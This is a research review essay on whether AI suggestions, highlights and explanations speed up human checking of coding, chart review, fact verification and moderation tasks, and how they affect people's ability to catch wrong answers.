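The paper reports a 46% time saving on long notes and no significant difference on short ones, and concludes that the tool is more useful for long texts. The 46% is based on an estimated typical difference of 123 seconds between the groups, which is smaller than the difference between their medians. Accuracy was somewhat higher with the tool for both lengths, but not significantly.

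However, the second group was faster both on the long notes with the tool and on the short notes without it, so its members may simply have been quicker coders. The notes were in Swedish, and five of the six people in the second group were from Sweden, compared with three of the nine in the first.

A rough calculation can separate the tool's effect from the difference in speed between the groups. It assumes that the first group always takes *g* times as long as the second, and that the tool multiplies coding time by *t* whatever the length of the note. The long notes then give *g*/*t* = 270/121.5 = 2.22, and the short notes give *g* · *t* = 119/101.5 = 1.17, so *g* ≈ 1.6 and *t* ≈ 0.73. The medians therefore also fit a tool that saves about 27% of coding time on both long and short notes, used by two groups that work at different speeds.

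An older tool saved no time. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, gave eight hospital coders in Taiwan the codes predicted by a BERT-based model. The median time per case was 5 minutes 43 seconds with the predictions and 5 minutes 39 seconds without. But the predictions raised the coders' median F1 score from 0.83 to 0.92.

The largest of these trials also took place in Taiwan. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, followed ten coding specialists for 13 weeks as they processed 10,688 discharge summaries. Each week, a rota assigned the coders to manual work or to one of three AI systems. All three systems significantly reduced average coding time.

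One of the three systems highlighted the key terms behind its codes. It saved the least time, but it also had by far the weakest model, so this result doesn't show that highlights are useless. Its F1 score on the summaries from the trial was 0.22, compared with 0.53 and 0.75 for the others. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the ranking, though, because the system that scored 0.53 saved more time than the one that scored 0.75.

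The timing of the trial may have exaggerated the savings. The coders used AI for 37% of summaries in October and 91% in December, so much of the manual coding took place in the early weeks. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that changes in workload or staffing could have affected the comparison. An earlier paper about a system at the same hospital, *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), based its claim of a lighter workload on how well the software's codes matched a specialist's, rather than on how long coding took.

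### Searching a patient's file

Among the studies that timed individuals, the largest saving comes from a system that highlights its evidence. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), two residents, a fellow and a medical student at a New York hospital filled in a research database from patients' records. Each entered data for ten patients by hand and for ten with suggestions from MedGemma 3, a medical language model. Clicking a suggestion opened the original note with the relevant passage highlighted.

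The median time per patient fell 62%, from 9.4 minutes to 3.6. Accuracy rose from 68% to 89%, measured against the answers of one experienced clinician. A typical patient had about 280 notes of roughly 1,500 characters each, which would take nearly five hours to read. The clinicians working by hand must have searched the file and stopped when they found a plausible answer, so they could easily miss a fact mentioned elsewhere.

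The time saved depended on how hard each fact was to find. The median time fell from 65 seconds to 13 for the date of diagnosis, and from 28 seconds to 8 for earlier precancerous changes in the colon. The saving was not significant for smoking history, a previous appendectomy or the type of bowel disease. The files were equally long in every case, but these simpler facts are probably easier to find without help.

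Neuse and colleagues did not test suggested values without highlights, so we don't know how much of the time saved came from the highlights. Clinicians may also have been faster partly because the interface gave them nothing to check when the model missed a value. In a separate test, the model found no values for three kinds of information, including family history of cancer, although the records contained them.

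### Evidence reviews and legal documents

Summaries have a less certain effect than highlighted passages in patients' files. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026), five experienced reviewers in Japan extracted information from English-language papers about mpox. They took 27.5 minutes per paper with summaries by OpenAI's o3 model and 34.5 minutes without. After adjustment for differences between reviewers and papers, the saving was 7.9 minutes, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.5 minutes to a saving of 17.3. The study included only 20 assessments. The reviewers also had to assess each paper and propose a clinical action without the model's help.

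*The Impact of Systematic Review Automation Tools on Methodological Quality*, a case study of a single review, reports a much larger saving. It compares two teams on the same six tasks, including assessing risk of bias. The manual team took 41 hours 33 minutes, and the team with automation tools took 11 hours 48 minutes. With only one team per method, the members' skill could explain some of the difference. The manual team also spent six of its hours learning how to do the tasks.

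Most research on automating systematic reviews concerns screening, in which reviewers decide from titles and abstracts which papers might be relevant. Tóth, Berek and colleagues (2024), in *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature*, found 123 articles on automation, 89 of them about screening. They conclude that most tools save only a modest amount of time over a whole review, and that the benefit in practice remains uncertain. They calculated the workload saved in published reviews as the share of records that software had screened, assuming that this replaced manual work, so their figures estimate how much reading was avoided and do not come from timed comparisons. In legal document review, Chhatwal and colleagues expect attorneys to save time, as does Mahoney, but none of them timed attorneys at work.

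### Does length or experience matter more?

People can skip more reading when a text is long, so longer texts should offer larger time savings. The table lists the timed results roughly from the shortest text to the longest. It omits the 2026 Taiwanese trial and the study that compared whole teams. The times are averages for the posts, trial reports and research papers, and medians for the rest.

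| Text | Help given | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media post | Tagged words | 18.1 s | 16.8 s |
| Short hospital note | Suggested codes | 102 s | 119 s |
| Long hospital note | Suggested codes | 270 s | 122 s |
| Hospital record, 2021 | Suggested codes | 5 min 39 s | 5 min 43 s |
| Trial report | Labels and highlights | 13 min 44 s | 12 min 35 s |
| Research paper | Summary | 34 min 30 s | 27 min 30 s |
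| Patient's file | Values and highlights | 9 min 24 s | 3 min 36 s |

The time saved seems to depend more on how much searching a task requires than on how long the text is. The longest text has the largest saving, but the savings in the table don't rise steadily with length. Trial reports are many times longer than the hospital notes, yet RobotReviewer's suggestions reduced the average time by only 8%. A clinician may have to look through hundreds of notes for one date, which takes a moment to confirm once found. An experienced reviewer can go straight to the methods section of a trial report, but still has to judge whether the blinding was adequate, and a highlight doesn't shorten that judgment much.

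The evidence on experience is mostly about opinions. The newer Norwegian reviewers liked the extracted sentences more than their senior colleagues did. In the 2026 Taiwanese trial, however, coders with less than ten years' experience were less satisfied than those with over 25, although Dai and colleagues had expected beginners to be keener. They suggest that junior coders may be unsure how to validate the software's suggestions. Beginners can use an extracted sentence to decide where to start reading, but a suggested code is hard to check without knowing the alternatives.

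Chen and colleagues' timings hint that slower coders benefit more, though they don't directly show the effect of experience. The four coders who were slowest without the predicted codes all became faster with them, while three of the four fastest became slower. Quick coders may lose time checking suggestions they didn't need. But each coder handled only a few cases, and people who happen to be unusually slow in one round tend to be closer to average in the next, whatever help they get.

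## Do people still catch wrong answers when the evidence is marked?

The studies of professionals mostly measured time. Verification studies can also count missed errors, because the researchers know in advance which answers are wrong. These studies report how often people accept right answers and how often they catch wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance.

Almost none of these studies used a text classifier. Most had people check answers to questions or facts extracted from an article, and one had them check verdicts on public claims. In all of them, a source text could show what was correct, which isn't true of many judgments about toxicity or deception. The results should apply best to labels that say whether a text mentions something, since checking the label "mentions older adults" is much like checking an answer to "How old were the participants?" They should apply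 less well to a label like "low risk of bias". People may also miss wrong labels more often than wrong answers, because a wrong answer usually names something specific, such as a place, that the reader can fail to find in the text, while a wrong label comes from the same short list as the right one and never looks out of place.

### An article, three paragraphs or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that a language model had extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. Each article had five facts to check: where the study took place, what technology it used, what threatened the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could read and search the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording was closest to the answer, according to a standard search formula.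 The third saw an explanation from GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model told to justify the answer. The last two groups could not open the article.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
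| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows are estimates, because Irons and colleagues plot the detection of wrong answers without printing the figures. Let *r* be the share of right answers that people accept and *c* the share of wrong answers that they catch. With 30% of the answers wrong,

accuracy = 0.7*r* + 0.3*c*

acceptance = 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *c*).

Subtracting acceptance from accuracy and solving for *c* gives *c* = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance)/0.6. For the explanation group, *c* is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865)/0.6, or about 0.40.

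People with explanations missed about 60% of the wrong answers, compared with 26% for people with the article, yet they were just as confident in their judgments. They also rated the system as more trustworthy, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.1, although all three groups were checking answers from the same system. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so a manager who looked only at that row might conclude that explanations nearly halve the checking time with little loss of accuracy.

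The three paragraphs seem to offer a much better trade-off. They cut the time by 28%, and people caught seven percentage points more of the wrong answers than with the article. That difference could be due to chance, since each group judged only about 240 wrong answers. But people also rejected 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% with the article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people tended to reject an answer when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it. If these readers could open the article, they would save less time but accept more of the right answers.

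The wrong answers may have been unusually easy to catch from paragraphs. The model's real answers were all correct, so the researchers told it to invent plausible false ones. For a study in Scotland, the false location was Alberta, Canada, and no paragraph in the article could support that. Real extraction errors often start from a sentence the model has misread. A search for wording close to the wrong answer would then return that sentence, and the reader might misread it too.

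The researchers also excluded the most careless checking, where people had barely opened the evidence or had finished an article in under 30 seconds. The times cover only correct judgments. About 85% of those judgments in the explanation group were acceptances of right answers, compared with 74% in the article group. If people accept faster than they reject, this difference exaggerates the time explanations save.

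The differences between groups also depended on the type of answer. For locations and technologies, accuracy was about the same in all three groups. The threats, findings and recommendations were lists or summaries that could draw on several parts of an article, and people judged these less accurately with an explanation than with the full text. Accuracy was also somewhat lower with the three paragraphs than with the full text, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. "Low risk of bias" is similar to these harder answers because it also depends on several facts. Irons and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Butcher and colleagues in which people worked faster with retrieved passages than with the full text but missed more of the key information.

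### Colouring the facts that the model used

Nguyen and colleagues asked 63 students to judge language models' answers to arithmetic problems and reading questions. Each student judged ten answers from a pool in which half were wrong, with up to two minutes for each. Both groups of students saw the same full text, but only one group saw colours on the key facts in the question and on the same facts where they reappeared in the model's worked answer.

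| | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.38 s | 47.26 s |
| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Students with highlights took 24% less time, but they caught wrong answers only slightly more often than they would have by tossing a coin. The evidence that highlights lowered accuracy on wrong answers is stronger than the evidence that they raised it on right ones. If the two groups were about equal in size and the published spreads are standard deviations between students, the difference in accuracy is about 2.6 standard errors on wrong answers, which would rarely happen by chance, but only 0.9 on right answers, which could easily happen by chance.

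The scoring may have exaggerated both differences. When students ran out of time, the researchers recorded the answer as rejected. This gave students credit for catching wrong answers they hadn't finished checking, and marked them wrong when the answer was right. The group without highlights was slower, so it probably ran out of time more often.

Highlights can be accurate and still mislead, as in some of the wrong answers that students accepted. One passage described a football game in which a kicker scored field goals of 46, 19 and 37 yards in the fourth quarter. The model highlighted only the first two and answered "two". Both highlighted facts were true, so a student who checked only those would agree with the count.

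In another example, the model marked all the right facts but worked out 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. Students could find that error only by redoing the multiplication. A classifier can make the same kind of mistake when it finds the right sentence but infers the wrong label from it.

### When does faster checking cost too much?

Whether highlights raise overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If *p* is the share of right answers, the students' overall accuracy would be

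0.845*p* + 0.548(1 − *p*) with highlights, and

0.788*p* + 0.722(1 − *p*) without them.

Highlights help more than they hurt when 0.057*p* > 0.174(1 − *p*), that is, when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. The table applies the students' rates and times to models of different accuracy.

| Model right | Accuracy, no highlights | Accuracy, highlights | Errors passed per hour, no highlights | Errors passed per hour, highlights |
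|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.5% | 69.7% | 8.0 | 17.2 |
| 75% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| 90% | 78.2% | 81.5% | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 99% | 78.8% | 84.2% | 0.16 | 0.34 |

When the model is right 90% of the time, highlights raise overall accuracy by about three points, but the checker passes 3.4 wrong answers an hour instead of 1.6. Part of the increase in wrong answers comes from working faster, since the checker gets through 76 answers an hour instead of 58. For 1,000 answers, highlights would cut the work from 17.3 hours to 13.1 and raise the number of wrong answers passed from 28 to 45, or one more for every 15 minutes saved.

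Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether people catch wrong answers. Someone who accepted every answer from that model without reading it would be 90% accurate, better than either group of students, but would catch none of the wrong answers. Overall accuracy also treats passing a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. If passing a wrong answer is three times as bad, the model must be right about 90% of the time for highlights to be worthwhile, ignoring the time they save. If it is ten times as bad, the model must be right about 97% of the time.

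Nguyen and colleagues use the same kind of formula to estimate that highlights would improve people's accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 17 sets of questions. The models were right at least 80% of the time on most of these sets. On one set about the positions of objects, the models with highlighting were right only 59% to 72% of the time, and people's estimated accuracy was lower with highlights than without them for all five models.

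The same calculation changes the ranking in the study by Irons and colleagues. If 10% of the answers had been wrong instead of 30%, and people had behaved the same way, overall accuracy would have been 92% with explanations, 89% with the article and 84% with the three paragraphs. People using the explanations would still have missed 60% of the errors, despite having the highest overall accuracy.

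But the students saw as many wrong answers as right ones, and people may behave differently when errors are rare. A checker who finds one error in a hundred answers may stop expecting errors and catch a smaller share of them, with or without highlights.

Current models are right more often than those in the student experiment, most of which date from 2024, but that doesn't make their remaining errors easier to find. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measured how well justifications help raters tell right answers from wrong ones, across seven models and five sets of test questions. Larger models and further training made answers much more accurate, but the justifications helped raters no more than before, and sometimes less, particularly when the answer was wrong. Most of the raters were language models, though a smaller study with people supported the method. A better model therefore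 leaves fewer errors, but the checker may still miss the same share of them.

### Two studies in which evidence helped

Highlights do not always make people less accurate. *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues, 2022) tested highlights on 470 reading questions, half of which the system had answered wrongly. Raters always saw the full passage. Some also saw a highlighted rationale, and others saw the highlight plus short bracketed notes explaining what a phrase referred to, as in "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun".

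Without highlights, readers took a median of 322 seconds per set of five questions. Highlights alone saved about 21 seconds per set (roughly 7%), and highlights with notes saved about 36 seconds (roughly 11%). Both savings were statistically significant, but the difference between them was not. This may be surprising, since the notes were meant to spare readers from looking up a name elsewhere in the passage.

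Highlights alone also raised raters' accuracy, by 0.24 in log-odds, and highlights with notes raised it by 0.16. If raters had been right 80% of the time without highlights, these gains would have brought them to about 84% and 82%. The analysis doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so raters may have gained mainly by accepting more right answers. But half the answers were wrong, and with that mix the highlights in the student experiment would have lowered overall accuracy by about six points, so the highlights here must have affected people differently.

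This may be because the system selected a rationale and then answered from the rationale alone, as FRESH does. When the rationale lacked the necessary information, the system often made up an answer. For example, one question was in what country a musician's troupe had won a gold medal. The system selected a sentence about the troupe beating competitors from a variety of countries, which doesn't show where the contest took place. A reader who sees that sentence highlighted next to the name of a country has good reason to doubt the answer. In the student experiment, the model had read everything and coloured facts that fitted its reasoning, so it was harder to see that the evidence didn't support the answer.

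In *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2021) recruited 525 crowd workers to judge a system's answers to questions people had typed into Google. The system had found its answers in Wikipedia, and half of them were wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. Some workers read the answer on a screen with either the sentence it came from or a longer paragraph. Others heard the answer spoken aloud, with or without evidence.

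| Evidence | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only, spoken | 68.1% | 40% |
| Confidence and sentence, spoken | 75.6% | 34% |
| Confidence and sentence, on screen | 74.7% | 32% |
| Confidence and paragraph, on screen | 77.6% | 30% |

Confidence here is the system's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. Every answer shown on screen came with evidence, so the fairest comparison is between the two spoken versions, which differ only in whether they include the evidence sentence. Adding the sentence reduced the share of wrong answers that workers accepted from 40% to 34%. On screen, workers took a median of 16.1 seconds with the paragraph and 10.4 seconds with the sentence, and the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Nobody had the full article, so the study doesn't show whether either is as good as reading it.

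The passages still misled many workers, often on the same questions. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua and showed a sentence describing him as a Portuguese priest and friar. The sentence has nothing to do with adoption, but it confirms that he was a religious figure, and workers often accepted the answer.

In another case, the system was asked how many teams play in baseball's National League and answered 30. According to its evidence, 30 teams play in the National League and American League combined, with 15 in each. The right answer, 15, was on the screen, but many workers seem to have stopped reading at the words that matched the question. In their feedback, 40% of participants who had read paragraphs suggested highlighting the key facts, but highlighting the first half of the baseball sentence would probably have misled even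 more people.

González and colleagues suggest that evidence helped because one good passage can confirm a fact, so their results are more relevant to labels that depend on whether something appears in a text than to labels that depend on the text's overall balance. They also removed questions where a correct answer came with irrelevant evidence, so workers never faced that case.

### Do people look at the evidence at all?

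In earlier studies where AI systems linked to their sources, people opened the links only 10% to 28% of the time. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, instead put the evidence on the same page as the task. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a language model's verdict of true or false and the model's certainty. Half the verdicts were wrong. People could click boxes to open two evidence documents.

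Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Free-text explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence (55% to 57%, compared with 83% without an explanation). People who trusted the system more said they relied less on the evidence.

Even so, participants used 35.7% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 73.4% of the right ones. Their other option was "do more research", and choosing it doesn't necessarily mean they had spotted the mistake. In an earlier small trial, Warren and colleagues had asked people whether each claim was true, but the participants concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the model. Changing the question brought attention back to the verdict. This makes the task more like verification, but it may also have made people rely on the model more than they otherwise would.

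The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used wrong verdicts. The rate was 39.5% with an explanation that defended the verdict, 32.1% with one that described the reasons for uncertainty, and 35.5% with none. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people with explanations accepted about 60% of the wrong answers. A likely reason for the difference is that Warren's participants could compare the explanation with the evidence, and some wrote that they had found faults in the model's reasoning this way. The tasks also differed in other ways, such as the option to postpone a decision, so access to the evidence may explain only part of the gap.

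### Does a verdict make people less careful?

Irons and colleagues explain their result with research on automation, which distinguishes software that gathers information from software that recommends a decision. Someone who sees three paragraphs still has to compare them with the answer, whereas an explanation presents the comparison as already done and gives a verdict, so the reader only has to agree. People who stop making the comparison themselves also learn less about the article, which makes the next error harder to notice.

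But the explanations differed from the paragraphs in other ways. The model wrote them in its own words, and the researchers had instructed it to argue for the answer. Sometimes it instead wrote that a wrong answer was incorrect, and the researchers kept those explanations, so participants may have caught some errors only because they read about them in the explanation. By contrast, the search formula selected paragraphs by their wording, whether they confirmed or contradicted the answer.

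The student experiment suggests that people can become less careful when evidence is coloured, even if the colours add no new information about whether the answer is right. Both groups saw the same answer and reasoning, but students with colours caught fewer errors. The model had chosen which facts to mark, and chose ones that fitted its answer, which may help explain the difference.

Marks can make people more inclined to accept a model's answers even when the marks signal doubt. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. In one version, red shading showed which words the model had been least certain of. People agreed with the model more often when they saw this shading, but their accuracy did not reliably improve. Perhaps the unshaded words looked more certain than they were.

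A classifier's highlight falls between the two kinds of evidence that Irons and colleagues compared. Like their retrieved paragraphs, it is original text without commentary, but the system usually selects it because it supports the label, which appears beside it. People would therefore probably detect fewer wrong answers with such highlights than the 81% detected with retrieved paragraphs.

An experiment could separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the selection. All participants would check the same labels, including real mistakes by a classifier, with the full document one click away. Each would see one of four versions:

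| | No verdict | With a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passage found by searching for the topic of the label | Passage only | Passage and "This supports the label" |
| Passage chosen to support the label | Passage only | Passage and "This supports the label" |

If the verdict causes the problem, people should catch fewer wrong labels in the right-hand column, whichever passage they see. If selection causes it, they should catch fewer in the bottom row, even without the added sentence. If both contribute, people should catch the fewest with the bottom-right version, and designers could improve it by removing the sentence or by also showing the strongest passage against the label. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations that argued both for and against a claim reduced but did not eliminate overreliance.

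The experiment would need about 290 judgments of wrong labels in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% in the share of errors caught. If each person judges four or five wrong labels, that means about 65 people per version, and somewhat more in practice because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. The researchers should also report decision times separately for right and wrong labels. A checker who spends ten seconds on every right label and thirty on every wrong one is probably noticing that something doesn't fit, and an overall average wouldn't show the difference.

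## What happens when the text does not settle the label?

A reader who doubts an answer about where a study took place can look for the place in the article, but there is nothing comparable to look for when the doubt is about the label "fake" on a hotel review. *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2023) mentions a classifier that used the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review, perhaps because real guests name the neighbourhood instead of the city. A reader can confirm that a review contains the word, but not that the word is a sign of a fake.

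Labels such as "toxic" and "disinformation" raise the same problem. A checker can see that a highlighted insult is in the post, but the post doesn't show whether most people would find it toxic. When the highlight is a claim in a news article, the checker may have only the article on the screen, and it doesn't show whether the claim is false.

### Fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked crowd workers to tell real Chicago hotel reviews from fake ones. The real reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other crowd workers had written the fakes. A linear classifier labelled 87% of the 320 test reviews correctly. Each version of the task had 80 participants, who each practised on three reviews and then judged 20 of the test reviews.

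| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Ten highlighted words, no label | slightly higher |
| The classifier's label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and heat map of ten words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (Classifier alone) | 87% |

Without help, people did no better than chance. Highlights alone produced a small but statistically significant gain. The colours showed which words had the largest weights but not whether a word pointed to "genuine" or "deceptive", because that would have revealed the label. Lai and Tan suspect that even the small gain came from the practice reviews. One participant noticed that "my" and "I" were highlighted many times in a fake practice review and looked for the same pattern afterwards.

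The heat map helped much more when the label was there too, but mostly by making people agree with the classifier. People who saw both followed the label 78.7% of the time. If *a* is the share of right labels they followed and *b* the share of wrong ones,

0.87*a* + 0.13*b* = 0.787 (agreement)

0.87*a* + 0.13(1 − *b*) = 0.725 (accuracy).

Solving these gives *a* ≈ 0.79 and *b* ≈ 0.74. People followed wrong labels almost as often as right ones and caught only about a quarter of the errors. The students who checked answers against a source caught 55%, even with highlights. Someone who followed the label in a random 78.7% of cases would have been right 71% of the time, so the participants' own judgment added little more than one percentage point to their accuracy.

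Other results also suggest that people responded more to the presence of help than to its content. A heat map of randomly chosen words raised agreement to 73.4%, significantly more than showing the label alone did. In a further experiment, Lai and Tan falsely told some people that the classifier was only 50% accurate, and those people still followed it more than people who had heard nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that the classifier was right 5 times out of 10.

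Participants who saw the label and the 87% figure were the quickest and the most accurate. Their sessions averaged 8.3 minutes, including practice and a survey, compared with about 11 minutes across all versions.

### Toxic by common consent

In the hotel experiment, the classifier was so much better than the participants that anything that made them agree with it raised their accuracy. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) designed their study to prevent this by choosing 96 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, including many that their model had misjudged. They had 54 crowd workers rate each comment and counted the share who found it toxic.

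Another 480 people predicted that share by choosing one of four ranges: under 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 75%, or over 75%. Some saw the model's prediction, some its highlights, and some both. The highlights came from the 2018 adversarial method, which is designed to mark every attack. The model predicted the right range for only 37.5% of the comments, and participants read in the instructions that the model was not entirely reliable.

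| | Comment only | Highlights | Prediction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.4% | 51.4% | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| Rated too mild | 27.6% | 35.3% | 31.5% | 33.7% |
| Rated too toxic | 17.9% | 13.3% | 16.0% | 13.9% |
| Seconds per comment | 10.2 | 9.8 | 11.9 | 10.0 |

Neither the highlights nor the prediction significantly changed overall accuracy, but highlights alone changed the kind of mistake people made. For every 100 comments, people underrated the toxicity of about eight more and overrated the toxicity of about five fewer. (The paper calls these false negative and false positive rates, but they are shares of all judgments, since the two add up to the total error.) Carton and colleagues think that people focused on the marked words and overlooked toxicity elsewhere. The model also left comments mostly unmarked when it classified them as harmless, and people were less inclined to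 question missing highlights than a highlighted phrase.

This shift may matter more to a moderation team than the average does, because moderators leave a threat online if they underrate it and remove a joke if they overrate it. Highlights would suit a site where the main concern is removing too much, but would make things worse where the concern is missing abuse.

People who saw the prediction and highlights were no faster than people who saw only the comment. The prediction alone slowed people down by 1.7 seconds, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion, and adding highlights brought the time back to about 10 seconds.

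Two simpler kinds of highlights did not differ significantly from the full highlights in accuracy or time. One marked only the worst phrase in each comment, and the other marked words from a list of toxic terms, regardless of context. If people had struggled to find the offensive words, the full highlights should have helped more than the simpler ones. Carton and colleagues suggest that people could already find those words, and that the hard part was predicting how others would react.

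### What thirty people did with the highlights

A label can also depend on a definition that the reader doesn't know. Qu and colleagues showed 30 people, most of them graduate students, the titles and abstracts of medical articles that a simple classifier had assigned to topics such as "mortality" or "surgery". Half the assignments were wrong. Each person checked 12 articles as plain text. For another 12, they also saw the classifier's confidence and could click a button to highlight the sentences that most influenced it.

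| | Plain text | Highlights and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.0% | 63.1% |
| Right labels accepted | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| Wrong labels caught (calculated) | 51.7% | 54.5% |
| Time per article | 105 s | 120 s |

The small gain in accuracy could be due to chance, but the 15-second increase in time was statistically significant. People's average confidence in their decisions also rose from 3.7 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale, although they still missed nearly half of the wrong labels.

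In interviews afterwards, 16 participants said the highlights affected how they read. Some started with the highlighted sentences, some spent longer on them, and some read nothing else. Others made up their own minds first and used the highlights as a second opinion, which would explain some of the extra time. Eleven said highlighting helped them finish faster. It may have done so on some articles, but participants took longer on average with highlights.

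People also learned from the highlights what a topic meant. One participant learned that "plasma" was a good sign of "hematology". This is useful if the classifier has learned the right meaning, but a reader who takes the definition from the classifier can't use it to catch the classifier's mistakes. Several errors came from words that appeared in an article but didn't support the label, such as a mention of the topic only as a subject for future research. One participant correctly rejected "surgery" for a COVID-19 article after noticing that it was about teaching surgeons online.

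Some people read a confidence figure just above the 50% cut-off as moderate confidence, although it meant the classifier was very unsure. Eighteen participants said they got almost no help with borderline articles, which had few highlighted sentences. Qu and colleagues tested confidence figures and highlights together, so the study can't show which slowed people down.

### Adding what the text leaves out

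If the text doesn't contain the deciding fact, an explanation in new words can supply it. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared such explanations with highlighting. In the study, 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists saw eight news items with truthfulness ratings from a simulated AI system. Two of the ratings were badly wrong. One group saw only the ratings. A second also saw a readability score and two kinds of highlights, one for claims that bore on the article's truth and one for emotional language. A third saw short free-text explanations, which could draw on outside sources such as fact-checking websites. People produced all the highlights and explanations, so the study tested what a very good system might offer.

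Crowd workers were right 73% of the time before they saw the AI's rating and 82% afterwards, compared with 75% for the AI alone. Journalists' accuracy barely changed, from 88% to 89%. The journalists were significantly more accurate than the crowd workers with highlights, but not with free-text explanations. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that explanations brought crowd workers close to expert level.

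That conclusion needs some caution because a real gap could easily have gone undetected with only eight to ten journalists seeing each version. The gap also wasn't significant in the version without explanations. Both kinds of explanation increased crowd workers' trust in the system. According to the paper, free-text explanations led to blind trust when the rating was wrong, especially among crowd workers. They could compare an explanation with the article, but not with the outside facts it relied on.

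The strongest evidence for free-text explanations comes from posts whose offensive meaning is implied. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) had 454 crowd workers moderate 30 posts, of which ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic and ten only looked toxic. The explanations either named the group a post targeted and the stereotype it implied, or gave the reason the post was harmless, such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate". Experts wrote one set, and GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, wrote another.

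Expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 points on the harmless ones that looked toxic. The model's explanations produced a smaller gain of 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts, and even that is uncertain because the paper's figures are not quite consistent. The two reported gains on these posts differ by 4.8 points, but a separate table gives 64.1% accuracy with expert explanations and 56.4% with the model's, a difference of 7.7 points.

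The model explained only six of the ten subtly toxic posts correctly, and its mistakes misled people. When it described one of these posts as harmless, 40% of people recognised the post as toxic, compared with 55% of those who saw no explanation. But its explanation of a post with a hidden stereotype about transgender people raised the share of right answers by about 20 percentage points. Current models would probably explain far more than six in ten correctly, which should bring their explanations closer to the experts'.

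People were slower with these explanations, taking a median of about 15 seconds per post compared with 10.6 without them. Even an explanation that only named the targeted group, in one or two words, added four seconds, so most of the extra time must have gone into thinking. Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues wanted people to think harder and consider the extra time acceptable, though they suggest showing explanations only for difficult posts.

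### Is the limit in the highlights or in the task?

The BiasX study and the study by Carton and colleagues do not establish that free-text explanations work where highlights fail. Nobody in the BiasX study saw highlights. Its expert explanations were always right and more or less revealed the answer, so someone who followed every one would have scored 100%, yet people reached only 64% on the subtly toxic posts. Carton and colleagues tested highlights from a model that was usually wrong. A fair comparison would use the same posts and make both kinds of explanation wrong equally often.

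Accuracy in the Wikipedia experiment had a ceiling, because each "right" answer was an estimate from 54 votes. If half of all crowd workers would call a comment toxic, the share among 54 of them will typically be off by about seven percentage points, so chance can decide whether the comment falls in the 25% to 50% range or the 50% to 75% range. If the true shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, about 15% of comments would land in the wrong range, and someone who knew every true share would score about 85%. The participants scored 54%, so most of their errors had other causes.

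Missing knowledge could explain much of the gap. A highlight marks words but doesn't give the rule that connects them to the label. According to research that Lai and Tan cite, fake reviews tend to be less specific about the layout of a place and to use less sensory language. A reader who knew this could check whether a review describes the room, though the check wouldn't be conclusive because some real guests write vaguely and some fake reviews are well written. Lai and Tan propose short tutorials to fill this gap in readers' knowledge.

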